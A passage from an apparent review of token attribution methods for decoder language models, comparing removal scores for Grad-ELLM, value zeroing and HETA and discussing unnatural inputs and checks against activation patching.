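Grad-ELLM had the best average removal score for both models, but on Llama this depends on one dataset, BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. Its score there was 2.40, while scores on the other four datasets were all below 1. Without BoolQ, value zeroing has the highest average, at 0.568, and Grad-ELLM drops to fourth with 0.550. Value zeroing also beats random on Llama when BoolQ is excluded, which it fails to do when BoolQ is included.

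### Methods tested by their inventors

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with nine others on GPT-J, Phi-3, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-70B. HETA takes a version of rollout weighted by the length of the value vectors and multiplies it by the sum of two other measures: the curvature of the answer's log probability, which can reveal an influence where the gradient is close to zero, and the change in the output from masking the token.

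Of the methods in the main comparison that the authors did not develop, only ordinary rollout counts the residual connection. On a task that separates related words with distracting sentences, rollout's removal score for GPT-J was 0.41, compared with 1.68 for ReAGent, a method based on replacing words, and 10.3 for HETA. For Llama-3.1-70B, rollout scored −1.48 on each of the three main datasets, while HETA scored 3.7 to 9.9.

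The size of HETA's lead is hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues ran the tests without controlling for how much text remains. Their scores are also on a different scale from those of Huang and Chan. HETA's retention scores are above 2, while Huang and Chan's retention score can't exceed 1 and their removal score can't be negative.

Another of their tests has a similar problem. It combines an irrelevant story with a passage that contains the answer to a question, then subtracts the credit given to the story from the credit given to the relevant words in the passage. Each text's credit adds up to 1, so the result shouldn't exceed 1, but HETA's scores range from 4.25 to 5.10. The published numbers must involve further scaling.

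HETA also has an advantage in any removal test because it masks tokens to calculate its scores. But masking alone doesn't explain its results. In a test of its separate parts on GPT-J, the masking measure scored 2.23 on removal, the weighted rollout 3.12 and the full method 9.78.

Each of the three 2026 studies proposes a method and reports that it did best on at least one main score. The researchers chose the settings and the competing methods themselves, so the comparisons may favor their own method, though this doesn't make the results wrong. Huang and Chan, for example, tried Grad-ELLM with five different numbers of layers and kept the best for each model and dataset, judged by the same kind of score they report. They ran most of the other methods with default settings. On Mistral, Grad-ELLM's average removal score was 0.520, against 0.517 for the next best method, and choosing the number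 of layers this way could easily produce a lead that small.

None of the three main comparisons includes ALTI-Logit or LRP. The best evidence on those two methods for recent decoders is still the grammar test, which doesn't remove any tokens.

There is also little evidence on whether contribution maps can explain a model's mistakes. Arras and colleagues scored only sentences in which the model chose the right verb form, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses factual prompts that the model completed correctly. Researchers can check whether the map for a correct answer points to the evidence for it, but there may be no agreed evidence for a wrong answer. To test the map in that case, they need to change the suspected cause and see whether the error goes away.

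### Unnatural inputs and compensation

A defender of decomposition can object that removal tests don't measure how the model processed the original text, which is what a decomposition describes. Replacing words with zeros produces an input unlike anything the model saw in training, so its output may change for reasons unrelated to the missing words. The model can also compensate by attending to other tokens. A poor removal score therefore doesn't show that the decomposition is wrong.

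The BoolQ results support the objection. Removing words at random from these prompts moved Llama's output 1.89 times as far, on average, as blanking the entire input. A score that high can't measure only lost information, because blanking the input removes all the information.

Huang and Chan also ran a version that reuses the attention weights from the original text, so that the model can't redirect its attention. The random score on BoolQ then fell from 1.89 to 0.69. Value zeroing had the best average removal score on Llama, at 0.532, compared with 0.466 for random. This test suits value zeroing, which also keeps the attention weights fixed, but the result suggests that changes in attention had hidden some of what value zeroing measures correctly. Reusing the weights doesn't fully solve the problem, since a few methods still scored above 1 on film-review sentences with Mistral.

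The reply to this defence is that people usually want to know what an answer depended on, and they can't learn that from an exact sum without some outside check. If removing tokens makes the input too strange, researchers can instead substitute values from another natural text, as in the study of gender cues, which used value patching.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* compared its scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B with the effects of activation patching on 200 indirect object prompts. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same in both rankings. The rank correlation across all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905, and the two methods always agreed on whether a head raised or lowered the score.

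A decomposition can therefore predict the effects of an intervention well when the input stays natural. But this check covers one task and one method, and it concerns heads rather than input tokens. To test tokens in a similar way, one could replace each word with a plausible alternative and check whether the change in the answer's logit matches the word's measured contribution.
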